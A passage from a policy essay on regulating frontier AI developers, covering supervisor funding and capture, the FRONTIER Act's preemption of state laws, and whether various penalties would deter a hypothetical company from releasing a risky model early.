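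Meta and TikTok challenged their first fees. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's decisions because the Commission had set the method for counting users in the decisions themselves, when it should have adopted it beforehand in a general regulation. The court kept the fees in place for up to 12 months to give the Commission time to correct this, and it did not remove the duty to pay. A legislature can avoid such a dispute by putting the formula in the law itself.

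Meta also objected that loss-making companies pay nothing, however many users they have. This would be a serious problem for AI, because Company A has spent far more than it has earned. A levy on AI development spending would work better. If five companies each spent $4 billion a year, a levy of 0.42% would raise IFP's $84 million. Company A would pay $16.8 million.

Fees can also make a supervisor afraid of losing a client. Washington Mutual, an American savings bank, provided 12 to 15% of the revenue of its regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision. Examiners recorded hundreds of problems at the bank, but the office did little about them before the bank collapsed in 2008. Congress later abolished the office. If five companies funded an AI supervisor, each would provide about a fifth of its income. The levy should therefore go to the treasury, and companies shouldn't be able to choose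 their supervisor.

An agency's own leaders can curtail its work even when its funding is independent. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, outside the yearly budget, but in February 2025 its acting director told staff to stop most work and declined to request the next payment.

### How supervisors come to serve the companies they supervise

Officials depend on companies for information. IFP notes that companies keep much of what they know about AI capabilities secret because of competition, and that briefings for policymakers are infrequent and vague. An official who hears only from Company A may come to see its limit of 25 percentage points as the natural one. The best safeguard is for the supervisor to do its own testing, with direct access to logs and a duty to consult outside experts.

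Hiring creates a second problem. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, wants experts to join CAISI for "tours of duty", after which many would return to the industry. Staff who hope to work for a company next year have a reason to go easy on it. However, Ed deHaan and colleagues found in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015) that SEC lawyers who later joined private firms had generally enforced the law more aggressively, perhaps to show their skill. A paid one-year ban on joining a supervised company seems a fair compromise, since a much longer one would put off recruits.

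Political pressure can stop even a competent supervisor from publishing its findings. After reports that CAISI had to stop publishing its test results, the Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let publication continue where possible. In his letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he noted that CAISI had, through its research, warned businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. A law requiring the supervisor to publish results within, say, 60 days, with sensitive details removed, would make such pressure harder to apply.

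The Commerce Department's handling of chip exports raises similar doubts. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents spent months investigating a large Nvidia customer for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure, and the order of events alone doesn't prove otherwise. A public record of companies' contacts with officials would make such suspicions easier to check.

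### How governments can turn supervision against a company

In June 2021 the Chinese ride-hailing company Didi sold shares in New York, reportedly against the Cyberspace Administration's wishes. Two days later the agency opened a security review, and it soon ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. In 2022 it fined the company 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) for breaking data laws. The violations may have been real, but the timing suggested to other companies that Didi was punished mainly for defying the agency. The Pentagon's unlawful retaliation against Anthropic shows that this danger also exists outside China.

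The FRONTIER Act offers some protection by barring the Secretary from issuing a second provisional order against the same activity without materially different facts. But the U.S. House text requires a technical assessment before a final order only if the Secretary has already published methods for such assessments, so a Secretary who published none could skip the assessment.

Congress could require the Secretary to publish the test methods and to run the same test on comparable models before a final order restricts any one of them. If competitors' models also failed, the government would have to restrict all of them or explain in court why it treated them differently. These requirements may protect American companies better than job security for the supervisor would, because since 2020 the Supreme Court has limited Congress's power to shield agency heads from dismissal.

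### National and state rules in the United States

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The sponsors aimed it at the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. States could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI, such as pharmacies, and decide what AI their own agencies buy.

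The June draft's override would have expired after three years, but the July bill's override has no end date. That override also has no delayed start, while the federal duty to publish a safety framework would begin a year after enactment. Company A might therefore have no state or federal duty to publish a framework during that year. California could argue that SB 53's duties aren't "new", and a court would have to decide.

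In return, state attorneys general could join the federal scheme and sue under it. But if the US Attorney General sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to stop. A federal official friendly to Company A could file a weak case and settle it cheaply.

The industry wants one national standard. Matt Schruers, who leads the trade group CCIA, argues that conflicting laws burden small companies most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He points to laws that require age checks while restricting the data needed to perform them. This conflict is real, but the FRONTIER Act wouldn't resolve it because the Act leaves state laws on minors in place. CCIA also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast, nearly all of that is extra tax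 revenue based on the group's own assumptions about AI adoption.

The burden is smaller for safety rules on the largest developers, because Company A can mostly comply with the three states' laws by following the strictest one.

Members of both parties oppose a federal override of state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* reports that the leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the June draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". The conservative Republican Chip Roy called federal override a "non-starter", according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

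In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the draft's override, warning that companies would use it to get state measures struck down in court. One signer was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose AI safety bill died after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia still thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

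On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would replace the override of state laws with a federal minimum, so that more protective state laws would survive. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026), she adds that the new version would put independent evaluators inside the largest companies, require reports of near misses, and let the government order specific fixes. Such orders would give the government an option between a critical report and a shutdown.

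A federal floor requires a way to judge whether a state law is more protective than the federal one. Suppose a state requires incident reports within 48 hours, but only when someone is injured, while the federal rule allows 72 hours and covers every loss of control. Neither rule is plainly more protective. Comparing each duty separately would keep both rules in force, so Company A would report injuries within 48 hours and other losses of control within 72.

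The November elections made the House more likely to pass a federal floor that states could exceed than a full override of state laws. Passage would be harder in the Senate, where Democrats will hold 56 seats and most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. If President Trump vetoed the bill, supporters would need 67 senators and 290 representatives, assuming every member voted. That is 31 more representatives than the Democrats' 259. Obernolte hadn't signed on to the changes by the end of November, and the White House wants a "minimally burdensome national standard". Trump has set up a task force with 120 days to recommend a federal response to advanced AI, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

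States will probably move first. Democrats will hold 30 governorships, and Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in Utah.

### Which penalties would change a release decision

Suppose Company A's new model raises novices' success at planning an attack by 30 percentage points, above the 25-point limit in the company's framework. Better safeguards would take 90 days. Releasing the model now would earn an extra $2 million a day after costs, or $180 million in total.

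| Maximum penalty | Amount for Company A over 90 days | More than the $180 million gain? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, $10,000 a day for failing to register | $0.9 million | No |
| FRONTIER Act, $1 million a day for one violation | $90 million | No |
| AI Act, 3% of turnover | $120 million | No |
| DSA, 6% of turnover | $240 million | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, $10 million a day for defying an emergency order | $900 million | Yes |

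A daily penalty of $1 million would reach the AI Act's 3% maximum for Company A after 120 days, and a daily penalty of $10 million would reach it after 12.

These figures assume that the authority always catches the company and imposes the maximum fine. If the chance of that is only 50%, the expected cost of the 6% fine falls to $120 million, and releasing the model becomes profitable. To deter the release, a single fine would then have to exceed $360 million, or 9% of revenue, about the share that Facebook paid in 2019. The 6% fine also applies only to breaches of the DSA, so it might not cover this release.

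The $10 million penalty is large enough even at 50%, but it starts only after the Secretary issues an order. When Company A decides whether to release, it faces the $1 million-a-day penalty for breaking its own framework. The larger penalty matters mainly because it makes the order credible. A company that expects officials to notice the breach and suspend the model within a week has little to gain from releasing it early.

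Fixed penalties also matter less to larger companies. A penalty of $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year, whereas Christoph puts 3% of Alphabet's turnover at more than €9 billion. But a percentage of turnover would be a tiny fine for a start-up with almost no revenue, which is why the AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million even when 3% of turnover is less.

Legislators could instead make the company give up everything it earned from the breach and also pay a percentage of its turnover. At 3%, Company A would give up $180 million and pay another $120 million. With a 50% chance of being caught, its expected cost would be only $150 million, which is less than it earned from the breach. The percentage would have to exceed 4.5% to make waiting cheaper.
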